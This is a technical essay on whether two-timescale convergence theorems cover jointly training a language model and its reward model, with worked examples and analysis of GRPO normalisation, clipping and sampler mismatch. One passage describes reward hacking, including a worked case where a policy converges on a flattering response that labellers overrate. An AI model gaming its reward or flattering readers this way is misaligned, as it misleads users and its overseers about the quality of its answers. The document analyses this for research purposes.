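# Do two-timescale convergence guarantees apply when a language model and its reward model are trained together?

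## The theorem, the training loop and the conditions to check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model to people's judgements of its answers. A second neural network, the reward model, gives each answer a numerical score after training on examples in which someone picked the better of two answers. Engineers usually train the reward model first, freeze it, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Some newer systems keep training both at once, so each network's target changes while it learns.

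Applied mathematicians have long studied whether coupled processes of this kind settle. The best-known answer comes from two-timescale stochastic approximation, the theory of paired noisy updates in which one changes much faster than the other. Its central theorem guarantees that the pair converges if several conditions hold. The theorem appears to fit joint training, with the reward model as the fast member, but whether it applies depends on those conditions, which mathematicians wrote for much simpler systems.

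### Policy, reward model and objective

Given a prompt x, a language model with parameters θ assigns a probability π_θ(y|x) to every possible response y. This distribution is called the policy in reinforcement learning. The reward model r_φ(x, y), with parameters φ, maps a prompt and a response to one number. Engineers commonly build it by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final output layer with one that produces a single score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

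Nobody observes scores directly. People supply labels, each saying which of two responses they prefer, and the Bradley–Terry model links labels to scores by assuming that they prefer y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting means choosing φ to make the collected labels as probable as possible, usually by gradient steps. Each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to one minus the probability that the reward model already gave that label, so a confidently predicted label changes little. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore identify differences in reward but not its absolute level,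 as Liu and colleagues point out.

The policy trains on the objective

J(θ, φ) = E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π_θ. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the policy equals the reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training, and it grows as the two part. The coefficient β sets the price of departing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for charging it: a policy trained on the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

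### Training both at once

If the reward model is frozen, only the language model's parameters θ change, so there is no coupled process to analyse. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that trains both models. A student language model learns to imitate a teacher, while a reward model learns, using the Bradley–Terry loss, to score the teacher's answers above the student's. The reward model keeps updating as the student's answers change.

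*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the version with preference labels as a repeated cycle of three steps. First, the current policy generates two answers to a new prompt, and a labeller picks one. Engineers then refit the reward model to all the labels so far. Finally, they optimise the policy against the refitted model's scores.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, found that retraining both models from scratch at every round becomes computationally demanding, so they updated the models in small steps instead. In the basic form of their online algorithm, a policy with about nine billion parameters writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts. For each prompt, a simulator trained on real human feedback chooses between two of the sixteen responses. The reward model takes one Bradley–Terry gradient step on the 64 choices,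 the policy takes a step using the updated scores, and then the policy takes another on 64 fresh prompts. Unlike the textbook objective, the penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own past parameters instead of a fixed reference. The optimiser is also different, because AdamW rescales the raw gradients. But the algorithm still updates two sets of parameters in turn, which is the structure that matters here.

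As mathematics, the skeleton is a pair of recursions:

φ(n+1) = φ(n) + a(n) [h(φ(n), θ(n)) + M(n+1)]

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + b(n) [g(φ(n), θ(n)) + M′(n+1)]

The numbers a(n) and b(n) are step sizes. The function h is the reward model's mean field, which is the average direction of its update. It equals the Bradley–Terry gradient averaged over the pairs of responses that the current policy would write and the labels that people would give them. The function g is the policy's mean field, the gradient of J with respect to θ with φ held fixed. M and M′ are the sampling noise that remains after subtracting these averages. The two updates are coupled because h depends on the policy, which writes the responses being compared, and g depends on the reward model, which scores them.

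The scheme has two timescales when b(n)/a(n) goes to zero, so that the reward model learns fast and the policy learns slowly. Alternating updates between the two does not ensure this. In the loop of Asghari and colleagues, the policy takes two steps for each step of the reward model, so the reward model could learn faster only if its steps were large enough relative to the policy's.

### Why a difference in speed helps

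The convergence argument goes back to *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997). A later paper with nearly the same title, *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024), restates it compactly. Small noisy steps along an average direction follow the solution of an ordinary differential equation (ODE) in the long run, because noise with zero mean cancels over many steps. Two step sizes give two ODEs that evolve on different time scales.

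Take a stretch of training over which the fast learner's steps add up to some fixed amount T. Over the same stretch the slow learner's steps add up to roughly T · b(n)/a(n), which shrinks to nothing as n grows. On the fast clock, then, the policy is as good as frozen, and the reward model follows

dφ/dt = h(φ, θ), with θ constant.

Suppose that this equation has a single resting point that attracts every starting point. Call it λ(θ), the fast equilibrium: the reward model that one would get by freezing the policy at θ and fitting for ever. On the slow clock the reward model has always just about arrived there. The tracking error, meaning the distance between φ(n) and λ(θ(n)), goes to zero, and the policy follows

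dθ/dt = g(λ(θ), θ).

If this second equation also has a single resting point θ∗ that its solutions approach from every starting point, then with probability one φ(n) converges to λ(θ∗) and θ(n) converges to θ∗. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to a nested loop in which the outer loop does not have to wait for the inner one to finish.

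A toy pair with one number for each learner shows what the separation buys. Let

dφ/dt = −φ − 3θ and dθ/dt = ε(φ + θ).

The pair converges to the origin for any positive ε below 1, but circles it forever at equal speeds (ε = 1). The two-timescale argument explains the convergence for small ε by letting φ settle at λ(θ) = −3θ. Substituting that value gives dθ/dt = −2εθ, so θ decays to zero. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, also gives stability as the reason for using two timescales. Ordinary stochastic approximation would be enough if the coupled equations were stable at equal speeds. They are not stable in actor–critic learning, where a policy trains alongside a network that estimates how well the policy is doing, but slowing one side down can restore stability.

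Speed separation can thus produce convergence where there was none. That makes it attractive for language models, which related analyses already discuss. For example, *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a five-timescale proof and offers language-model fine-tuning as an application.

### The five conditions

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, applied the theorem to generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN pairs a generator, which produces synthetic images or text, with a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator is meant to be the fast learner, as the reward model is in RLHF. In the letters of the recursions above, their five conditions are these:

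1. *Lipschitz gradients.* There is a constant L such that moving the parameters by a distance d changes h and g by at most L · d. The average update may bend but must not jump or steepen without limit.

2. *Step sizes.* The sums of a(n) and of b(n) are infinite, the sums of their squares are finite, and b(n)/a(n) goes to zero. Steps shrink slowly enough to cover any distance and fast enough for the noise to average out, and the policy's steps become negligible beside the reward model's.

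3. *Noise.* M and M′ are martingale-difference noise with bounded variance: given everything that has happened so far, each averages to zero. Sampling may make an update imprecise but may not tilt it.

4. *Attractors.* For each θ the fast equation has a stable resting point λ(θ), which is a Lipschitz function of θ, and the slow equation has a stable resting point θ∗. Each learner has somewhere to settle, and the reward model's destination shifts only gradually as the policy changes.

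5. *Bounded iterates.* Neither φ(n) nor θ(n) grows without limit.

According to Heusel and colleagues, networks with smooth activation functions can satisfy the first condition, but networks built from ReLU units do not, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero. They add that randomly drawn mini-batches satisfy the third condition if the gradients are bounded.

The fourth condition has a stronger and a weaker version. Borkar's 1997 version requires a unique, globally attracting equilibrium on each timescale. Heusel and colleagues require only local attractors, each with its own basin, and cite a later theorem by Karmakar and Bhatnagar to justify the weaker condition. As Heusel and colleagues reproduce it in their appendix, that theorem also requires the fast learner to eventually stay inside a compact part of the right basin, which their main text doesn't mention. This requirement matters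 for a neural network because no other condition on the list forces a training run into any particular basin. The theorem's conclusion is also weaker, since the limit may be a set of points.

The fifth condition, boundedness, differs from the others because it concerns the outcome of the run, not its setup. Borkar remarks that one usually has to establish it separately. Vidyasagar proves boundedness instead of assuming it, as do Mahadevan and colleagues, but both proofs need stronger assumptions about the stability of the equations.

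Some of these papers use a(n) for the fast step size and others use it for the slow one, so readers should check each paper's notation before comparing them.

| Source | Fast learner: variable, step, mean field | Slow learner: variable, step, mean field |
|---|---|---|
| Recursions above | φ, a(n), h | θ, b(n), g |
| Borkar (2024) | x, a(n), h | y, b(n), g |
| Heusel and colleagues | w, b(n), g | θ, a(n), h |
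| Vidyasagar | φ, β_t, g | θ, α_t, f |
| Mahadevan and colleagues | x, α(n), h | y, β(n), g |

The β in the last two rows is a step size and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.

### What kind of point the limit is

Both mean fields are zero at the limit, so the policy's expected update at θ∗ is zero while the reward model stays at λ(θ∗), and vice versa.

Heusel and colleagues go further and call the limit a stationary local Nash equilibrium, a point where neither learner can improve its own objective by making a small move alone. The conditions don't seem to guarantee this. In the toy pair, the slow equation is gradient ascent on φθ + θ²/2, and the pair converges to φ = 0, θ = 0. If φ is held at 0, the slow learner's objective becomes θ²/2, which is at its minimum at θ = 0, so a small step in either direction would improve it. The pair converges to this point only because φ reacts whenever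 θ moves. A jointly trained policy could in principle converge in the same way to a point it would leave if the reward model were frozen.

The policy need not end up maximising J(θ, λ(θ)), its objective with the reward model's reaction taken into account. *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions in two timescales with non-additive iterate dependent Markov noise* (Yaji and Bhatnagar, 2018) describes a case where something like this does happen, in which one learner maximises a function that the other minimises, and the limit is a saddle point of that function. This case doesn't cover a reward model fitted to labels, because its objective is the likelihood of the labels, which is not the policy's objective with the sign reversed.

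The theorem also doesn't bound how long convergence takes. *A Tale of Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning with the Tightest Finite-Time Bound* (Dalal, Szörényi and Thoppe, 2019) describes asymptotic results of this type as a rudimentary check that an algorithm converges given infinite time, and contrasts them with bounds whose constants one could compute.

### Void, weakened, intact

Failed conditions weaken the guarantee to very different degrees. The guarantee is **void** when its conclusion no longer follows and may be false. The toy pair never settles if its two speeds are equal, so losing the speed separation voids the guarantee there.

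The guarantee is **weakened** when a lesser conclusion still holds, such as convergence to a set, to a neighbourhood, or at a slower rate. Borkar's 2024 paper, for example, drops the requirement that equilibria be unique, which fails when one learner runs gradient descent on a non-convex loss with several minima. The paper still proves that the slow learner ends up in a set, but the limiting dynamics can keep circulating within that set instead of settling at a point.

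A condition is **intact** when it holds, or when someone can make it hold at little cost.

These verdicts are about whether the theorem guarantees convergence, not whether a training run will converge. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a run that doesn't meet them may still converge for other reasons.

### Three responses to one prompt

One case small enough to check completely has a single prompt and three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the probabilities are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Its average true reward is 0.575, compared with 0 for the reference, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.266.

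The reward model is a table of three scores, φ = (φ₁, φ₂, φ₃). The policy is a table of three logits θ = (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃), with π_i proportional to e^(θ_i). Both start at zero. At each step the policy draws two responses independently, a labeller compares them with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the true rewards, and the reward model takes a gradient step (if the two draws coincide, it stays put). The policy then draws one more response and takes a gradient step of its own. Every update raises some entries and lowers others by the same total, so the entries of each table always sum to zero, and this removes the ambiguity about the level of the scores. Whenever a table, seen as a vector, grows longer than 5, a projection shrinks it back to length 5. The mean fields are

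h_i = 2π_i Σ_j π_j [σ(r_i − r_j) − σ(φ_i − φ_j)]

g_i = π_i [(φ_i − θ_i) − Σ_j π_j (φ_j − θ_j)]

where r_i is the true reward of response i. In words, the reward model moves until its predicted label frequencies match the real ones, and the policy moves until its logits match the scores.

The Lipschitz condition holds because both formulas are smooth and the parameters cannot leave the ball. Without the ball's limit on φ, no single constant L would work, because the slope of g with respect to θ grows in proportion to the scores.

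The step sizes a(n) = n^(−0.6) for the reward model and b(n) = n^(−0.9) for the policy meet every step-size requirement. After 1,000 steps the policy's step is about an eighth of the reward model's, and after a million it is about a sixtieth.

The noise condition also holds. Each update uses a fresh sample from the current policy, so its expected value given the past is exactly h or g, and updates are bounded on the ball.

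The attractor conditions take more work to check. For the reward model, the expected log-likelihood of the labels is a concave function of the scores, and it is strictly concave if the policy gives every response some probability. On the ball, every response has a probability of at least about 0.0008, so the fast equation has a single equilibrium, the true reward table λ(θ) = (1, 0, −1). This is the same for every θ, so λ is Lipschitz.

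The argument for the policy cannot rely on concavity. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that the RLHF objective is non-concave even when the policy is a plain table. But with φ at (1, 0, −1), the slow equation is gradient ascent on J, so J rises along every path until the gradient is zero. By the formula for g, this happens only where the logits equal the scores, so θ∗ = (1, 0, −1), the logits of the optimal policy.

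The projection guarantees boundedness, but it also changes the algorithm, and Dalal and colleagues warn that the non-linearity it introduces complicates the analysis. The limiting equations now cancel any outward motion at the boundary of the ball, which can create new resting points where the update points straight outward. Concavity rules out such points for the reward model. The policy has none either, because the formula for g allows one only if the largest and smallest logits differ by less than 2, and on the boundary they differ by at least 6.1.

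All five conditions hold, and the reward and policy tables converge to the true rewards and the optimal policy. In this example the limit is also a Nash equilibrium, since each table is the best reply to the other. The example is this simple largely because λ(θ) is constant, which depends on a reward table that can represent the true rewards exactly and a policy that keeps trying every response.

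The theorem does not guarantee that the limit is a policy people would want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that, in full-scale systems, a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may converge on a new and better-hidden form of reward hacking, in which responses earn high scores without being good. In the three-response example, suppose that the second response flatters its readers, and that labellers compare the three as though their rewards were 0, 1 and −1. The five conditions still hold, and the policy converges with probability one to (0.245, 0.665, 0.090), which has an average true reward of 0.155.

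## Discrete tokens: smooth objectives with noisy gradients

The three-response example casts doubt on the common objection that this theorem can't be borrowed from GANs because text is discrete and no gradient passes through the choice of a sampled word. The example's responses were as discrete as any token, and all five conditions held. Much the same argument works for a full language model, though the gradients are noisier.

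### Why the average is smooth

For a single prompt, the expected reward is

Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y).

The sum has finitely many terms when the vocabulary is finite and strings have a maximum length, as in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Each π_θ(y) is a product of next-token probabilities, which the network computes by applying a softmax to real numbers called logits. The parameters θ affect only the weights π_θ(y), since the reward of a given string doesn't depend on them. A small change in θ might raise the probability of "cat" from 31% to 31.2%, and the expected reward would also change only slightly. The sum is therefore smooth in θ wherever the logits are.

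Discrete tokens pose even less of a problem for the reward model. It takes finished strings as input, so it can be differentiated with respect to φ in the ordinary way, and its mean field h is again a finite sum weighted by smooth probabilities.

The network itself can violate the Lipschitz condition. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this choice is discrete, so a small perturbation can activate different experts. The probabilities can then jump. Because the routing causes this jump, the same problem would occur if the model produced continuous outputs instead of tokens.

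### A gradient that never touches the tokens

Nobody can add up the whole sum: a vocabulary of 100,000 and a length of 100 tokens give 10^500 responses. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, however, the gradient is itself an average over responses:

∇_θ Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y) = Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y) = E[r(y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y)].

The score-function estimator, or REINFORCE, estimates the gradient by drawing a response y, computing its score ∇_θ log π_θ(y), and multiplying the score by the response's reward. It differentiates only the probability of the response.

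Suppose a policy with one parameter θ writes A with probability p = σ(θ) = 0.8 and B otherwise, and that A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. The score is 1 − p = 0.2 for A and −p = −0.8 for B. The gradient estimate, which is the reward times the score, is 0.2 in 80% of draws and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.16, which equals p(1 − p), the derivative of the expected reward.

The noise M′ therefore averages to zero, as the third condition requires, if the response is sampled from the current policy. The score ∇log π_θ(y) also averages to zero, because its mean, Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y), is the gradient of Σ_y π_θ(y), and that sum is always 1. Subtracting a baseline from the reward therefore doesn't change the mean update, as long as the baseline, such as the average reward, doesn't depend on the sampled response.

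### How much noise

The condition also needs bounded variance. With respect to the logits for one token, the score is a vector with 1 in the place of the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of probabilities, as *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives. If token v was the one sampled, its squared length is 1 − 2π_v + Σ_u π_u². Averaging over v gives

1 − Σ_u π_u²,

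which is never more than 1.

The scores of successive tokens each have mean zero given the text so far, so the cross terms vanish in expectation and the expected squared lengths add up. For a response of at most L tokens, the expected total is at most L. To pass from logits to parameters, let K be the largest factor by which the network's derivative can stretch a vector. If rewards lie between −R and R, the variance of the estimate is at most R²K²L, which is finite and grows in proportion to the maximum response length.

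The bound of 1 per token is loose, because language models are usually confident about the next token. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. At the start of training, 63% of positions had a top token with probability at least 0.99, and each such position adds at most 0.02. Together with their figures for lower probability thresholds, this caps the average at about 0.21 per token at the start and 0.08 after 360 steps.

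Response length still affects the rate. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, assume a bounded, Lipschitz score and rewards of 0 or 1, and find that the safe step size must shrink as responses get longer. For step sizes above the safe threshold, they construct a case in which every update points in a favourable direction but the success rate still falls to zero.

The KL penalty's gradient has finite variance, even though it is unbounded. It has the same form as the reward gradient, with log π_θ(y) − log π_ref(y) in place of the reward, and log π_θ(y) has no lower limit. Heusel and colleagues justified the noise condition by saying that gradients are bounded, but the condition requires only a finite second moment. A response with a log-probability of −20 is drawn about twice in a billion samples, so its square of 400 adds less than a millionth to the average. In general,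 p(log p)² is at most 0.54 for any probability p, and with N possible responses (three or more) the average of (log π_θ)² cannot exceed (log N)². The reference model is frozen and gives every response some probability, so log π_ref is bounded. The score is also bounded for a given K and L, which completes the bound on the variance, although that bound is very large for long responses.

### Why text was harder for GANs

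The worry about discreteness comes from the way GANs learn. When a GAN generates an image, the discriminator's score has a derivative with respect to each pixel, and the chain rule carries that derivative back into the generator. If the output is instead a chosen character, a small change in the generator usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the derivative is zero.

Designers of text GANs got around this in two ways. SeqGAN (2017) treated the generator as a policy and the discriminator's output as a reward, and estimated the gradient with the score-function estimator. Others fed the discriminator the softmax probabilities instead of chosen characters, so that derivatives could be backpropagated to the generator.

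Heusel and colleagues tested separate learning rates on a system of the second kind, which generated 32-character strings. They measured how closely the frequencies of short character sequences in generated text matched those in real text, with 0 as a perfect match. Over ten runs, a discriminator with three times the generator's learning rate reached 0.35 for four-character sequences and 0.74 for six-character sequences, against 0.38 and 0.77 with equal rates. The gain is small and hard to interpret, because the equal-rate version gave the discriminator ten updates for each generator update, which arguably made its discriminator the faster of the two. The experiment is also weak evidence about RLHF, where the policy samples discrete tokens and the score function supplies the gradient.

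### Updates with a different average

An unbiased estimator therefore satisfies the noise condition. A biased one also satisfies it trivially if the mean field is defined as the average update, because the remainder then has mean zero. But the theorem then describes a different field. If the policy's average update is g̃ instead of g, its resting points need not be stationary points of J, and it may have no resting points.

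Several standard features of language-model training change the average update. Most measurements of this effect come from training in which a program marks answers right or wrong, but engineers use the same update rules with learned rewards.

**Dividing by the standard deviation.** Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of G responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that it only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G. The division does more. If a policy solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and for large groups the average update is

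∇p / √(p(1 − p)),

which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) arrives at essentially the same objective.

On a single prompt, the division changes only the length of the true gradient, as *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds. Across many prompts, it also changes how much weight each prompt gets. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the gradient from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

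With a KL penalty, the change of target shows up even with one prompt, because GRPO adds the penalty after dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose there are two responses with rewards 1 and 0, a uniform reference and β = 1. With the plain estimator, the policy settles at a probability p = 73% of giving the better response. With Bay and Yearick's exact formula for groups of eight, it settles at 91%. In the limit of large groups, the reward gradient exceeds the penalty gradient at every p, so the logit grows without bound and the policy never settles. The attractor condition therefore fails, even though the original objective has a maximum.

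The mean of right-or-wrong rewards determines their standard deviation, which is why an objective like 2 arcsin √p exists. This no longer holds when a learned reward model gives real-valued scores, because two policies can earn the same mean reward with different spreads. The field ∇μ/s, where μ is the mean and s the standard deviation, is then generally not the gradient of any function. It still points in a direction that increases μ for one prompt, but when several prompts share parameters, there may be no single quantity that training increases.

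It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) proves that under mild conditions the division speeds up convergence by acting as an adaptive step size. The division helped at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the variants were statistically indistinguishable. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) finds differences about as large as those between random seeds, though over only 80 training steps of a one-billion-parameter model.

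**Dividing by length.** GRPO also averages each response's loss over its tokens. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, while short correct answers are reinforced most strongly per token. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) identifies this as a pressure towards long wrong answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones during GRPO training of a small Qwen model, though harder problems may account for part of the difference.

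Here too the objective disappears. With |y| for the length and μ for the mean reward, and leaving the standard deviation aside, the average update is

∇E[r/|y|] − μ ∇E[1/|y|].

The first term is a gradient, but the second generally isn't, because μ changes with θ. The Dr. GRPO variant drops both divisions, which makes the gradients noisier according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Suk and Duan's threshold explains why engineers might hesitate to drop the division by length, which is a crude way of taking smaller steps on long responses.

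GRPO and its predecessor PPO often take several gradient steps on one batch. They weight each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time, and use clipping to stop rewarding further movement once that ratio leaves an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping does nothing on the first step, when the ratio is 1, but removes part of the average update on later steps.

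Coin-flip rewards isolate the effect because they make the true gradient zero. Park and colleagues found that the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell under such rewards in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. They also copied a model after one ordinary update and changed only the clipping in the next update. The upper clipping limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005, so the two effects don't cancel.

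Some models get better at mathematics when trained on random rewards, so researchers dispute whether this bias also provides a learning signal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, bound the clipping term and conclude that it carries no meaningful learning signal. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two checkpoints of one model on identical responses with identical random rewards and got mean gains of 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, so the starting model evidently matters a good deal.

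Large systems sample responses with one program and compute gradients with another. Because of rounding and implementation differences, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so responses come from a distribution q that differs from π_θ. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, consider a reward that is always 1. This reward gives the model nothing to learn, and the average update is zero if the two programs match. If they don't, the score no longer averages to zero, and the update pulls the trainer towards the sampler. The sampler then receives the trainer's new weights, so the error feeds into later updates.

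Mismatch between the sampler and the trainer can badly harm training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares a standard sampler with one built to match the trainer exactly. In a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with the standard sampler but climbed to 0.753 with the matched one. In a smaller model, 17.3% of sampled tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to the one implied by their reward, compared with none under exact matching.

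Reweighting each token by π_θ/q removes the bias in the next-token distribution, but Yu and colleagues measured a second moment of 22.9 for the weights in a mixture-of-experts model, compared with 1 without correction. Capping the weights brings back some bias. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the sampler's average score at every token. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested this subtraction with a low-precision sampler on arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy was 26.4% without correction and 46.5% with the subtraction, matching the ordinary sampler. When the sampler kept its initial weights throughout the run, accuracy with the subtraction was only 12.2%.

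Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to numerical differences staying roughly constant while the error from stale weights grows with the trainer's updates. This also matters for the theorem, because if step sizes shrink to zero and the sampler's delay is bounded, stale weights become nearly current and probability ratios stay inside the clipping interval. Both biases then fade, but numerical differences and the two divisions remain however small the steps get.

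These biases are easy to miss in training metrics. In the zero-mismatch comparison, one failing run's KL looked normal for the first 700 steps, even though its reward was already dropping. Engineers can test for an engine mismatch directly, with little effort, by setting every reward to 1, switching off the baseline and the KL penalty, and checking whether the average update differs from zero. Using coin-flip rewards instead tests for clipping bias in the same way.

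Discreteness alone therefore does not violate the smoothness or noise conditions. It weakens only the convergence rate, because longer responses bring more noise. A persistent bias is more serious because it removes the guarantee of reaching a stationary point of J. The two models may still converge to a resting point of the altered field, but if that field has no resting point, as in the two-response case with large groups, convergence is no longer guaranteed either.

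## Training data that change with the policy

The two-timescale theorem doesn't require training examples to come from one fixed distribution, so data that depend on the policy don't in themselves violate its assumptions. Supervised learning usually does assume a fixed distribution. Joint training of the reward model breaks that assumption by design, because the policy that generates the responses people compare keeps changing.

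### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

When the current policy writes both responses in every new comparison, the reward model's mean field is

h(φ, θ) = Σ π_θ(y) π_θ(y′) [P(y ≻ y′) − σ(r_φ(y) − r_φ(y′))] ∇_φ(r_φ(y) − r_φ(y′)),

where P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that people prefer y, and the sum runs over all pairs of responses. The policy's influence on the data sits inside h, as weights on the pairs. History enters only through the current φ and θ, so the remaining noise averages to zero, as in the three-response example.

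Actor–critic methods depend on the same argument, since the critic learns from data that the current actor generates. Mahadevan and colleagues cite them as a standard use of two timescales, in which the critic learns quickly and the actor slowly. RLHF is easier in one respect, because engineers can draw each prompt independently, whereas an actor's successive states are correlated.

The argument also holds when engineers choose which pairs to label, for example by picking the two responses with the closest scores. As long as the selection rule uses just the current parameters, it changes only the weights in h. Fresh on-policy data therefore still satisfy the noise condition.

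### One best fit for every policy

The theorem also requires the fast equilibrium λ(θ) to shift only gradually as the policy changes. It doesn't shift at all in the ideal case, where labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with some true reward and some setting φ* of the network reproduces that reward. For any single pair, the expected log-likelihood is highest when the predicted probability equals the real one, and φ* achieves this for every pair. The policy only determines how much each pair counts in the average, so no change of policy can make another setting fit better.

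If labels are unlimited and the policy gives every response positive probability, every pair of responses has positive weight in the reward model's fit. All best-fitting reward models then have the same score difference for each pair, so λ(θ) is constant up to adding the same number to every score. This is why the equilibrium in the earlier three-response example was the same for every θ. Real training can differ from this ideal case because some labels are old, the policy no longer writes some responses, or the reward model cannot represent people's preferences.

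### Replayed and stale labels

Labels are expensive, so engineers reuse them. A reused comparison comes from an earlier policy, so its expected update depends on earlier parameters as well as the current φ and θ. As a result, the error around h no longer averages to zero given the past.

*Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise* (Karmakar and Bhatnagar, 2015) gives a more general theorem that covers the case where the memory is limited. Each update may depend on an extra state Z, whose next value depends on its present value and on the current parameters. Z must take values in a compact space, and its transition probabilities must vary continuously with the parameters. Each learner then follows its update averaged over the stationary distributions that Z would have if the parameters were held fixed.

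A buffer that holds the latest 10,000 comparisons fits this description, with Z as the buffer's contents. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible contents, so the space is compact, and the chance of each new entry varies smoothly with θ. If the policy stopped changing, then after 10,000 new comparisons the buffer would contain only that policy's responses. The stationary average is therefore h(φ, θ), the same field that fresh data give. The theorem of Mahadevan and colleagues would not cover this case, because its noise has one stationary distribution that does not depend on the parameters.

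The guarantee still holds with a limited buffer if step sizes shrink to zero. With constant step sizes, the policy keeps changing by a similar amount while a comparison is in the buffer, so the reward model may always lag slightly behind it. Training is then guaranteed only to converge near the limit.

By contrast, an archive that keeps every label, as in the textbook cycle of *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, changes more slowly as it grows. If each round adds the same number of labels, the archive after n rounds reflects the average of all the policies so far, and the newest policy has a weight of only 1/n in that average. The archive is in effect a third learner with step size 1/n. Under the earlier schedule b(n) = n^(−0.9), it is even slower than the policy, though after a million steps the policy's step is still only about four times as large.

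The reward model then settles at the best fit to the archive instead of at λ(θ). This does no harm if a single reward fits every policy's data. Otherwise the two-timescale guarantee does not apply as stated, and a proof would have to treat the archive as a third variable.

In practice, keeping old labels seems to help. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward model refitting and policy training. A reward model with seven billion parameters replaced human labellers, and a much smaller one was trained on its choices. The small model's training data were either the newest labels, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all labels so far. Using all labels gave the best policies, as judged by the large model. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the newest labels, so the advantage of using all labels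 probably comes mostly from having more data, up to four times as much by the last round.

Labels can also become stale because people change. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extension of its framework in which a population's response depends on the history of deployed models. If labellers get used to a model's style, even a fresh label depends partly on the models they saw earlier. Karmakar and Bhatnagar's theorem could include the labellers' state in Z, but only if that state evolves in a way that meets the theorem's conditions.

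To check whether stale data harm the reward model, engineers can train one copy of it on the buffer and another on the same number of fresh comparisons, then test both on new responses from the current policy.

### Responses the policy stops writing

The argument for a constant λ(θ) needs every response to have positive probability, but a tiny probability is of little practical use. If the policy writes 200,000 pairs of responses to a single prompt, a response with probability 10⁻⁴ appears about 40 times on average among the 400,000 draws. One with probability 10⁻⁶ appears about 0.4 times on average, so it is probably never compared with anything. Real datasets spread their labels over many prompts, so they cover each prompt far more thinly.

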